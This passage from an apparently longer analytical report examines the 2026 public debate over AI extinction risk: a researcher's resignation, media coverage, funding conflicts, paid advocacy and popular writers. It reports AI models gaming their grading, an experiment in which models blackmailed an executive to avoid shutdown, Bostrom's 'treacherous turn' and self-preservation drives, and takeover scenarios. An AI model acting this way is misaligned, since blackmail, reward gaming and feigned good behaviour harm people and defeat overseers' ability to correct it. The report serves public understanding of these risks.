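Amodei also largely sided with Coxon, telling CNN on 13 September that their views overlapped far more than they differed, as paddo reports. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published a day earlier, began with the fear that AI would start improving itself, at Anthropic and elsewhere. But the two men wanted different remedies. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban. paddo concludes that they never disagreed about the danger, only about who should be in control. That fits most of what they wrote, though Coxon also thought the companies had given up too early on stopping the race.

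### Christiano's warnings

Paul Christiano's alarm was more surprising. He helped develop the method of training AI with human feedback, and in 2016 he wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei and others. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worried that training rewards AI models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models were learning to game the grading.

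Christiano had been publishing his estimates for years. In a 2023 post called *My views on "doom"*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, without a date, and warned readers not to take the precise number seriously. He had long taken the risk seriously, but by November 2026 he expected a takeover much sooner. This change is more informative than an isolated warning because it suggests that something he saw in those years changed his view. If his three-year forecast is wrong, readers will also be able to see that fairly soon.

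### Junior and senior researchers in the press

The headline on Chivers's article presents the pioneers as confirming a warning by a researcher who was about thirteen when deep learning took off in 2012. Hinton, whose photograph illustrates the article, had been giving much the same warning since 2023. Because the younger researcher's thread was the news, reporters treated the older scientists' opinions as a reaction to it.

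Reporters had no stock phrase for Coxon like "godfather of AI", so they had to find other labels. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* says he went from obscure researcher to notable critic "literally overnight". The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* also uses a mocking label, and its summary names Coxon but refers to the much more senior Hubinger only as "another Anthropic AI safety specialist". Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* puts his age in the headline. Articles about Hinton usually begin with his achievements, but these began with Coxon himself, presumably because there was little published work to describe.

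These few headlines mostly fit Goodell's account, though they can't show how the press as a whole treated Coxon. He had a hot topic, wrote clearly, caused controversy and made a colourful figure as a young man leaving one of the world's most sought-after jobs. But most of Goodell's scientists had spent years earning their reputations, while Coxon had no public reputation and relied first on the names of his two employers and then on Hubinger's.

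### Who arranged the interviews

People soon questioned whether the resignation was as spontaneous as it looked. Eighteen minutes before the thread appeared, the *Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive article quoting Coxon, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo explains this as an ordinary press embargo, in which a reporter gets a story early but agrees not to publish it until a set time. That seems likely, and it means Coxon had prepared the announcement, as most people would.

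Ben Goertzel, who has worked on general AI for decades and runs a company that develops it, goes further in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon belonged to a network of people worried about AI before he joined either company, and that he chose his moment with the network's help. Goertzel also calls Coxon's fears "heartfelt" and Coxon himself "the real thing technically".

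On 24 September the media company Pirate Wires made a more specific accusation in a post, which SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the forum Free Republic as *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. Citing unnamed sources, Pirate Wires claimed that DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent clients in AI safety, was booking Coxon's interviews. One source said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known campaigner on AI risk, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. Coxon had already said that he wasn't working with any third-party organisation.

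Both accounts could be true if the firm began to help after he said this, though advance bookings for Soares would suggest that someone there knew of the resignation beforehand. The accusation rests on people readers can't identify or question. Using a publicist would not be a scandal in itself, since the companies Coxon criticised employ whole departments of them. A false denial would be more serious, because much of the thread reports what colleagues told him in private, and readers have to trust his honesty for those claims in a way they don't for his arguments. They depend on it much less now that colleagues have publicly confirmed his account.

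### Why this thread and not the others

Lichtenberg counts at least four similar earlier resignations or mass statements since 2023, most of them by more senior people, and suggests that Coxon's timing was better. In early 2026 Americans turned against the AI data centres that companies were building. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. Hinton, by contrast, had warned a public that was still mostly amazed by ChatGPT. Lichtenberg adds that ideas can spread through an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for people finding a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeating it to others. Both true and false claims can spread this way, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against Coxon's claims.

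paddo thinks the replies made the difference. When earlier researchers resigned, their former colleagues mostly kept quiet, whereas this time senior people agreed in public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) has a related explanation, that millions of people were discovering for the first time that leading researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction.

The July statement had far more senior names than the replies to Coxon, and public opinion can't have changed much in six weeks, but it caused far less stir. So a receptive public and the agreement of senior researchers were not enough to draw that much attention. Coxon also used plain words, "kill us all", where the July signatories had written about capabilities accelerating beyond our ability to understand or control them. He gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months before any of them would have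 vested, which made the accusation that he was advertising the company's product hard to sustain. And he publicly disagreed with his employer, which Hinton had declined to do.

A researcher who has considered the risk, thinks it manageable and stays in the job lacks these advantages. Academics who thought the panic was misplaced also had no dramatic event of their own and had to write in response to Coxon's. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls the claim "absolutely preposterous" and admits to not wanting to write about it. Gary Marcus, whose reply Hamiel recommends, is well known, but most of the others reached only the readers of their own blogs.

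One of the more substantial replies came from Sebastian Benthall, who studies the social effects of technology. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula from risk analysis,

*R* = *H* × *E* × *V*,

where *H* is the probability of some hazard, *E* is the value of what is exposed to it, and *V* is how vulnerable that is to the hazard. In the extinction debate, *E* is every human life from some date onwards, which is enormous. Benthall's complaint is that people then name the hazard simply as "AI", a word too vague to have a probability. This is a good objection to many of the headlines, and a partial one to the thread, where Coxon did mention hacking and the acquisition of power but did not explain how they would lead to everyone's death. The formula also shows why vagueness doesn't make the problem go away. With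 *E* that large, the product can be large even if *H* and *V* are small, which is Price's argument in another form.

### What signatures and resignations are evidence of

A signature shows that someone was willing to be publicly associated with a statement. It means more when the signer risks something by signing, and when the statement is specific enough that some of their colleagues would refuse to sign it. The 2023 statement on extinction was vague about remedies but made a startling claim about the danger, so it showed what the signatories feared. *Pacing the Frontier* shows mainly that many people who build AI think they may need a way to slow it down.

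Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than signing a statement, so it is better evidence of sincerity. It can also be evidence about the companies, but only if the person learned something inside that an outsider wouldn't know. Goertzel's account matters because, if Coxon already expected disaster before he joined OpenAI, his leaving is weaker evidence of what he saw there than if he had arrived unconcerned.

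How strongly a public resignation suggests danger also depends on how many researchers could have resigned. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, each with a 0.1% chance of resigning with a public warning in a given year if the company's work is reasonably safe, and a 0.3% chance if it is dangerous. Someone who follows one researcher, chosen in advance, and sees that person resign with a warning should triple their odds that the work is dangerous. A newspaper reader, however, hears about whoever resigns. The chance of at least one such resignation is about 63% at the safe company and 95% at the dangerous one, so a reader who began at even odds and learned only that somebody had resigned should put the chance of danger at about 60%.

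The number of resignations would be more informative than any single resignation, since the dangerous company would average three a year and the safe company one. But frontier AI companies have grown very quickly since 2023, and doubling a company's staff should double the number of people who resign in alarm, even if its work hasn't changed.

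## Employers, funders and paid messages

A researcher can know a subject thoroughly and still have a reason not to say everything about it. This is common in AI because the companies that own the most capable systems also employ many of the people who understand them best. A person who knows less but has nothing to lose by speaking may be a more reliable source on some points, such as whether a company has kept its promises.

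### How interests affect what people say

Many company researchers own shares in their employer that may be worth far more than their salaries. When the company is about to sell shares to the public, these researchers have a reason not to say anything that would lower the price. They seldom need to lie, because they can talk about the exciting parts of their work and leave out the worrying ones.

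Hiring can bias what a company's staff say even if all of them are honest. Self-selection, which helps explain researchers' optimism in surveys, also happens inside companies, because employees who come to think building advanced AI is wrong tend to leave or miss promotion. Nonprofits that campaign about extinction have the opposite bias, because they attract few people who think extinction is unlikely. Checking whether a speaker is sincere, as people did with Coxon, won't detect this bias.

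Tenure protects a professor's job, but it doesn't guarantee grants or the computing time that modern experiments need. Companies provide some of both, as do donors worried about extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a reprinted *Washington Post* report, describes wealthy technology donors spending hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to get elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Scholars with company ties also get far more news mentions than their colleagues, so the academics readers see most often have the clearest conflict of interest.

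Campaigners depend on donors who already believe in the cause, and they would lose their jobs if the problem turned out to be imaginary. Their donors can also have conflicts of interest. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the largest funders of AI safety work, were early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo told the *Post* that many people in the movement risked being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt those companies.

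Popular writers and video makers need an audience, which can affect how they present a finding, as with an Anthropic experiment from June 2025. The researchers gave each AI model access to a fictional company's email, which revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese article about who profits from anxiety over AI, recounts that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials. The researchers had deliberately left the models almost no legitimate options. When they removed both the threat of shutdown and the conflict over goals, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone, and Anthropic had never seen the behaviour in real use.

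A member of Anthropic's alignment team said the point of the experiment was "to have something to describe to policymakers" that would feel real to them (Willison, 2026). Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, published one about the experiment that hardly anyone watched. After he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, the video got 10 million views. Nobody made anything up, but the researchers wanted to persuade officials and Spartz wanted viewers, so neither had much reason to dwell on the conditions of the test.

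### The right to warn

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed. One departing employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign, expecting to give up shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms and let former staff keep their shares.

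The following month, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously, and Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements silenced the people who knew most. They added that whistleblower laws were little help, because these mainly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks that worried the signatories came from legal work.

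The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that ban criticism about risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to encourage open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. This last request was the hardest to grant, because an employee may misjudge what is dangerous or reveal details that would help a criminal. The signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, but those secrets often include what the next model can do, which is what the public most needs to know.

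OpenAI may not have been the only company with such terms. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises one critic's claim that Anthropic had hidden similar clauses in severance agreements and backed off only after people criticised OpenAI.

Secret agreements like these make silence very hard to interpret. Before May 2024, few former OpenAI employees criticised the company, but this was almost no evidence of whether they had complaints, even though an outsider could reasonably have concluded that few did. The agreements also made sincere praise from former employees less credible, since nobody could be sure that they were free to criticise.

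### Do companies hide the danger or exaggerate it?

Some people suspect AI companies of playing down the dangers of AI to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies did with smoking, while others suspect them of exaggerating the dangers because customers may assume that an AI powerful enough to be dangerous is also useful for everyday work.

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the term *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into warnings. If a social media company exaggerates how well it can manipulate people, a critic who calls the company a threat to free will is repeating its sales pitch. Vinsel mostly blamed academics and journalists, but others have since made a similar complaint about executives who issue the warnings themselves.

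AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that talk of catastrophe shifted attention from harms that AI was already causing. It contrasts American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021, which did not list societal collapse among AI's risks, with a September 2023 speech in which the president of the European Commission repeated the words of an open letter. This is good evidence that the warnings reached officials, but not that companies planned the result. AlgorithmWatch works on present harms, so it competes for attention with those who warn of catastrophe. Its argument does show that the same company could exaggerate remote dangers and play down present ones.

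How much a listener should trust an employee's warning depends on whether employees are under pressure to reassure people or to warn them. Suppose employees would call their company's technology safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 60% of the time if it were dangerous, because they feel pressure to reassure people. A listener who starts at even odds and hears an employee call it safe should be only about 61% confident that it is. If the employee calls it dangerous, the listener should be about 89% confident that it is, since few employees would say so about safe technology. But if warnings were good for business, employees might give them 60% of the time when the technology was safe and 95% of the time when it was dangerous. The same warning would then justify only about 61% confidence of danger.

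The best evidence of whether executives exaggerate or hide the danger of AI would be what they say in private. If they exaggerate it, they should sound calmer in private than in public, and if they hide it, they should sound more worried. Coxon's account of private fear, which colleagues confirmed, suggests that they hide it. Internal emails would be better evidence than anyone's recollection, and courts sometimes force companies to hand them over.

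Lobbying leaves a more public record. In 2024 a Californian bill called SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, and allowed the state to sue them over catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the statement on extinction a year earlier. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened enforcement, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. Someone can believe in a danger and still think a particular bill is bad, so the companies' opposition doesn't prove the executives' fears were insincere. But it counts against the idea that they voiced those fears to get regulation.

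Critics of Anthropic often say that it frightens politicians into passing rules that smaller rivals can't afford. In October 2025, Amodei (2025) answered criticism of the company's policies in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He described its approach as "speaking honestly about risks and benefits", but any company would say that. The Californian law that Anthropic supported that year is a better defence, because it puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million and so largely spares small companies.

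Statements to investors are also useful, because a company that misleads them can face lawsuits. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing mentioned possible "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on safety. This is weak evidence, since lawyers put nearly every conceivable risk into such documents, but it suggests that the warnings carry risks for the company, whatever value they have as advertising.

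Anthropic took a more expensive step on 30 November 2026, when it paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This presumably costs Anthropic sales, though a model too dangerous for the public also sounds impressive. Anthropic had earlier sold a dozen organisations, including Apple, access to a restricted model. According to Huxiu, the page announcing this included both a warning that there was no way back and a price of $125 per million output tokens (fragments of words). The pause will be better evidence of sincerity the longer it lasts and the more customers Anthropic loses to rivals during it.

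### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatories by the following evening.

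Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) names the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, as the statement's organiser. The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says that the Center "joined" a coalition, although both contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the Center. The Center also organised the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei signed.

The signatories disagree about whether Anthropic exaggerates the danger. Nate Soares and Roman Yampolskiy think the danger is at least as great as the company admits. Steven Pinker has dismissed such fears for years, and Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. They share a complaint about Anthropic's conduct, and people can check much of that without settling how dangerous AI is.

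One of the Center's three charges was that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning everyone else about it. Another was that in February the company had weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, by dropping promises to pause even if its rivals did not. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, had said at the time that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it was "open for business". The pause in November was close to what Anthropic had stopped promising to do, but the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, which is why the critics wanted the promise.

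The remaining charge was that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken safety bills. In October someone had leaked a draft federal bill that the company was circulating. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a defence by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices, and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz, who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, found the terms unacceptable even as a compromise. The draft may show self-interest, or Anthropic may only have doubted that Congress would pass anything stronger.

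Anthropic had dealt with the general complaint before. In April the *Post* summarised the company's position as wanting more scrutiny of all AI companies, including itself. Coxon described a belief among Anthropic's staff that it must get to superintelligence first. Anyone who shares that belief will see no contradiction between warning about the race and taking part in it, though the belief is also very convenient for the company.

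Most of the best-known signatories have never done AI research, but that matters less here than usual. Oliver Hart won a Nobel Prize for work on contracts and Lawrence Lessig is a law professor, so both know a lot about promises that companies can quietly change. A few signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company.

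### Paid posts and advertisements

Both sides of the argument over regulation now pay people to talk about AI online. On the industry's side, the best-documented case is Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not name its donors. *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*, a 2026 investigation by *WIRED*, found that the group first paid lifestyle influencers to praise American AI, then shifted to presenting China's progress as a threat. Marketing agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. The account of the campaign's goal comes from an agency employee and is not inferred from the posts.

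Build American AI has ties to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). The Texas Tribune (2026) names Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, among its backers. Huxiu reports that OpenAI denied having any organisational link to the fund or giving it company money. Even if that is true, readers may wonder how much the distinction matters when the donor is the company's president. An offshoot of the fund spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for a Texas congressional candidate that didn't explicitly mention AI.

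The evidence about the 80 influencers whom Model Republic identified is more indirect. Its investigator found over 8,000 posts, most of them not about AI, whose links passed through a tracking address that apparently belongs to Urban Legend, a marketing firm. Under its archived terms, the firm pays creators for each click or sign-up. At least two dozen campaigns were about AI. The most common themes were attacks on Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" and support for the Trump administration's policy on selling chips to China. Only three of the promoted articles were cautionary about AI.

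The tracking links are documented, and they strongly suggest that payments were made. Who the clients were is mostly a guess. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Several campaigns would have benefited the chipmaker Nvidia, but that doesn't show that Nvidia bought them. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic has an interest too, since its website links to the accounts of The Midas Project, a watchdog group whose founder signed the MisAnthropic Statement.

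Safety groups have announced much of their spending. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched a campaign for stricter regulation with a budget of up to $8 million, starting in five states. According to Huxiu, its two main advertisements show farmers, carpenters and young parents, and almost no technology. A public relations firm working on the campaign also recruited teachers, builders and veterans to make videos, and paid even those with few followers. *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* (Bensinger and Thompson, 2026) mentions a campaign that paid ordinary people to call for tighter AI regulation. A viewer may mistake a paid teacher's video for a spontaneous opinion even when the sponsor has announced its budget.

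Sponsorship can bring a small group a large audience. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.8 million for one episode it sponsored of *SciShow*, Hank Green's science programme. The sponsor doesn't seem to have bought Green's opinion, since he told the *Post* that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60% of their output for eight weeks to AI's effects on society. That requirement set their subject but not their conclusions, whereas a sponsor's script can set both.

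Sabine Hossenfelder, a German physicist with a popular YouTube channel, described being offered such a script in September 2026. A lobbying group that would not name its client had offered her a high fee to say that AI would destroy humanity. Huxiu reports that the group had already chosen the papers she would cite and how frightened she should look. Hossenfelder refused, and said other people were paying for optimism in the same way. Her account is plausible, given what reporters have found elsewhere, but it rests on her word. Without a name, nobody can ask the group for its side or find out whether an established safety organisation was involved.

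### Who pays for the journalism

The news organisations that investigate these payments also have dealings with AI companies. The *Post*'s report on safety groups disclosed the paper's content partnership with OpenAI but did not mention that the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Condé Nast, which publishes *WIRED*, agreed in 2024 to license its articles to OpenAI, while the *New York Times* has sued OpenAI for using its articles without permission.

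Charities pay for some reporting on AI directly. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters in established newsrooms, partly with money from donors who worry about the risks of AI. Critics usually object that a donor can influence coverage without editing any article, by paying for reporters who already find the donor's subject important. Defenders reply that editors keep control and that many newsrooms couldn't otherwise afford a specialist. The second point is a serious one, because generalist reporters depend heavily on press offices.

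AI companies also give newspapers money. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft funded a programme that pays for AI specialists at several American news organisations, including the *Inquirer*. Those specialists help the business use AI and don't report on the technology, but an editor might still hesitate to offend a company that pays for a colleague. Licensing deals may create a larger conflict of interest, because they help pay for the whole newsroom.

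### Discounting a claim without dismissing it

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) describes the charge as a $1 billion plot by a network of billionaires. Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium, and traced much of their money to a few donors. The donations are well documented, but the claim that they produced the distrust is an inference, and not a very good one. The Seismic Foundation found that the public ranked extinction last among its worries about AI, below jobs and relationships, which is an odd result if campaigners about extinction had created the worry. (Seismic is a group of marketers working on AI safety, so it has a reason to find that the public needs more persuading.)

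Other writers infer a plot without tracing any money. In *Who’s Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, Welborn (2026) reposted an Issues and Insights editorial after Coxon's resignation. The editorial argued that such a sudden panic "can't be organic" because there are no accidents in public relations. But it then quoted similar warnings by Stephen Hawking in 2014 and the novelist Frank Herbert in 1965, which suggests that people can have this fear without a public relations campaign.

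Knowing who paid for a message helps explain why it reached so many people, but a paid message can still be true. Payment matters more when the audience has to take more on trust. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of Anthropic's safety policy, so it matters little who funded complaints about the change. When a mother on TikTok describes what frightens her, viewers have to rely on her honesty, so a hidden fee is a good reason to believe her less.

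Disclosure rules help only if people follow them. In NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026), a sting operation before the American midterm elections, 35% of the TikTok influencers agreed to promote candidates without disclosing the payment. Viewers also learn little from a label naming "Build American AI" unless the group names its donors, and labels can't show whom a company chose not to hire.

Disclosure is most useful for spotting opinions that aren't independent. Someone who sees several influencers share the same article in a week can't know that one agency paid them all unless the influencers say so.

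## The case for popular writers and celebrities

A hidden fee is a good reason to distrust a speaker, but many popular writers and celebrities who talk about AI don't receive one. Their defenders can make four arguments. First, writers can explain what specialists know and connect subjects that specialists keep apart. Second, outsiders can raise a danger before researchers consider it respectable. Third, outsiders don't depend on an AI company for a living. Fourth, everyone should have a say in which risks to accept, with or without a credential.

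### Explaining and connecting

Jeffrey Ladish, a security engineer, left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems might evade human control. After a couple of years he decided that there was plenty of research on this and too few people who could explain it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he told a room of video makers in Berkeley that the public doesn't talk about "mesa-optimizers" and that "no one will understand you". (A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that has developed a goal of its own, which may differ from the one its trainers had in mind.) Ladish gets further with strangers in bars and airports by saying "I think we might all die". That starts a conversation but gives no reasons for believing it, so someone still has to write an explanation of those reasons.

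In January 2015 the blogger Tim Urban published two essays about AI on the website Wait But Why. Urban was not an AI researcher and spent about three weeks reading for the first essay. He used stick-figure drawings and jokes to explain Ray Kurzweil's idea of accelerating progress, Jack Good's intelligence explosion and Nick Bostrom's account of how a machine with a harmless goal might kill everyone. To illustrate Bostrom's account, he invented Turry, a robot arm that practises writing greeting notes, becomes superintelligent, wipes out humanity and goes on writing notes. Elon Musk recommended the essays on Twitter.

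Urban explained the main ideas accurately but was less careful about the evidence. He told readers that the median expert expected human-level AI by 2040, but that date came from Müller and Bostrom's survey, which over-represented enthusiasts for general AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, agreed with much of what Urban wrote but published a long list of corrections. For example, he doubted that technological progress speeds up as reliably as Kurzweil says. Presumably far fewer people read the corrections than the essays.

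Specialists can also recruit a writer. For *AI 2027*, forecasters did the research and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a popular blog, rewrote it as a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over its research. In one ending people slow down and keep control, and in the other the machines kill them. The story connects chip supplies, espionage, alignment and politics in Washington and Beijing, which experts usually discuss separately. JD Vance, the American vice president, mentioned having read it.

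A physicist who blogs as titotal then examined one of the forecasting models behind the story's dates. The model gave much the same dates whether AI systems started out very capable or barely capable, which is a bad sign in a model meant to extrapolate from present abilities. Lifland and the other forecasters accepted some of the criticism and revised the model.

A scenario that joins several fields can also seem more likely than it is. If a story needs five developments, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). A reader who finds every step plausible may well think it will probably happen. But someone has to join the fields, because politicians will have to deal with all of them at once. A scenario with dates is at least easy to check, and the forecasters have checked this one in public.

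### Raising a subject early

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best example of an outsider raising a subject early. Bostrom is a philosopher, and his dense book was an unlikely bestseller. It made three ideas well known. The first is that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and stay switched on. The second is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent machine could have a very stupid goal. The third is the "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak, because misbehaving would get it switched off, and stops behaving well once nobody can stop it. Musk recommended the book in his tweet comparing AI to nuclear weapons, and Bill Gates praised it too.

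Many AI researchers dismissed Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as philosophy. The leaders of deep learning, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were enjoying their first great successes after decades of neglect, and mostly played down the danger of superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio are now two of the most prominent people warning about it. Bostrom, a philosopher, was freer to write about it in 2014 because his career didn't depend on what machine learning researchers thought of his work.

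Some of the book has aged badly. In one example, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Any current language model can explain why that isn't what they meant. Bostrom had allowed for a machine that understands what people mean but doesn't care, so his argument holds up better than his example. He also worried a great deal about one project pulling far ahead of the others, but several companies have so far stayed within months of one another.

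Campaigners also proposed slowing AI down before the companies did. No major company heeded the March 2023 pause letter. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the people building AI as converging on the view that a slowdown might soon be necessary, and Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" for one.

Outsiders who were early are easier to remember than those who were wrong. In 2000, Bill Joy worried as much about self-copying nanomachines, which nobody has built, as about intelligent robots. Some insiders also spoke early, including Stuart Russell, who discussed the risk from AI at a research conference in 2013, a year before Bostrom's book. The outsiders' record justifies letting them put questions on the agenda, but it gives little reason to accept their answers.

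### Freedom from AI companies

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies began to talk more urgently about the danger of AI. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, responded with a statement titled *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Greer argued that nobody could really trust "anything these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should believe them about the danger and demand strict regulation. This position is slightly awkward because it relies on the word of people Greer calls untrustworthy. Still, it is reasonable for a citizen to hold, and an employee of one of those companies could hardly publish it.

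Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made fuller use of this freedom in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller in September 2025. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody chooses what the systems end up wanting. Their main comparison is with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and produced people who like sweetness so much that they invented calorie-free sweeteners. In their view, a superintelligence whose wants had drifted as far from its makers' intentions would have no reason to keep us alive. They therefore ask for a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, with international monitoring of the most advanced chips. The halt would end a large part of the frontier companies' business.

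Critics who also take the danger seriously object that companies, unlike evolution, test their models and retrain them when something goes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that tests on weak systems may not apply to the first system strong enough to escape, and that people would get only one attempt at it. The dispute is serious, but people who see only the title won't learn that it exists.

Blunt language has other risks. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer was among those who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The Inquirer reports that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book. One person's crime doesn't show how a book affects readers in general, and Yudkowsky and Soares advocate treaties, not violence. But someone who tells a mass audience that a few companies are about to kill everyone has to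 consider how the least stable people in it might react.

Not every popular writer is independent, and the most widely read essay of 2026 came from the industry. Matt Shumer, chief executive of OthersideAI, which sells an AI writing assistant, published "Something Big Is Happening" on his blog on 9 February. Losey, in *Something Big Is Happening*, says Shumer's essay had more than 80 million views on X within days. The version in *Fortune*, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), opens by comparing the moment to February 2020, when a few people were stockpiling toilet paper and everyone else thought they were overreacting. Shumer wrote that AI could now do the technical part of his own job, that lawyers and accountants would soon have the same experience, and that readers should start using the best models at once.

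Shumer's essay explained AI's progress to people who don't follow it, which researchers had mostly failed to do. Brown complained at the time, in *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, that nobody in the industry "speaks normie", meaning the language of those people. Shumer correctly told his family and friends, who had no reason to know, that the models had improved a lot in a year.

The extrapolation to other jobs was weaker. A programmer's AI assistant can run code to check whether it works, but a lawyer may not find out for years whether a contract was any good. *Fortune* also published a rebuttal, Chilson and Frazier's *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), which accepts that AI can complete long, complex tasks very fast but calls the tone and most of the conclusions "irresponsible". *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* is less critical of the facts but also finds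 the conclusions questionable, and it discloses what Shumer's company sells. Shumer sells AI, so he benefits when people follow his advice to adopt it quickly, but that doesn't make the advice bad.

The figure of 80 million should also be treated with some caution. The essay ran to 5,000 words. In *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future*, Malik (2026), who started and stopped a dozen times, was sure that very few people had read the whole thing. Most readers probably took in little beyond the comparison with the pandemic.

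Even writers with no ties to the AI companies depend on them for facts, because outsiders can't inspect an unreleased model. They mostly work from what the companies publish, as Drew Spartz did when he retitled his video after a detail in an Anthropic paper. They can judge that material more freely than an employee could, but they can't report what the company left out.

### Choosing which risks to accept

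Even if every researcher agreed that superintelligence had a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of curing most diseases, people could still disagree about whether to build it. Someone with a fatal illness might accept those odds and a healthy parent might refuse them, without either being wrong about the technology. This is the strongest of the four arguments because it would hold even if outsiders knew much less than researchers about the technical questions. Collins and Evans similarly distinguished having a stake from having expertise in their example of London financiers who owned sheep but didn't understand them.

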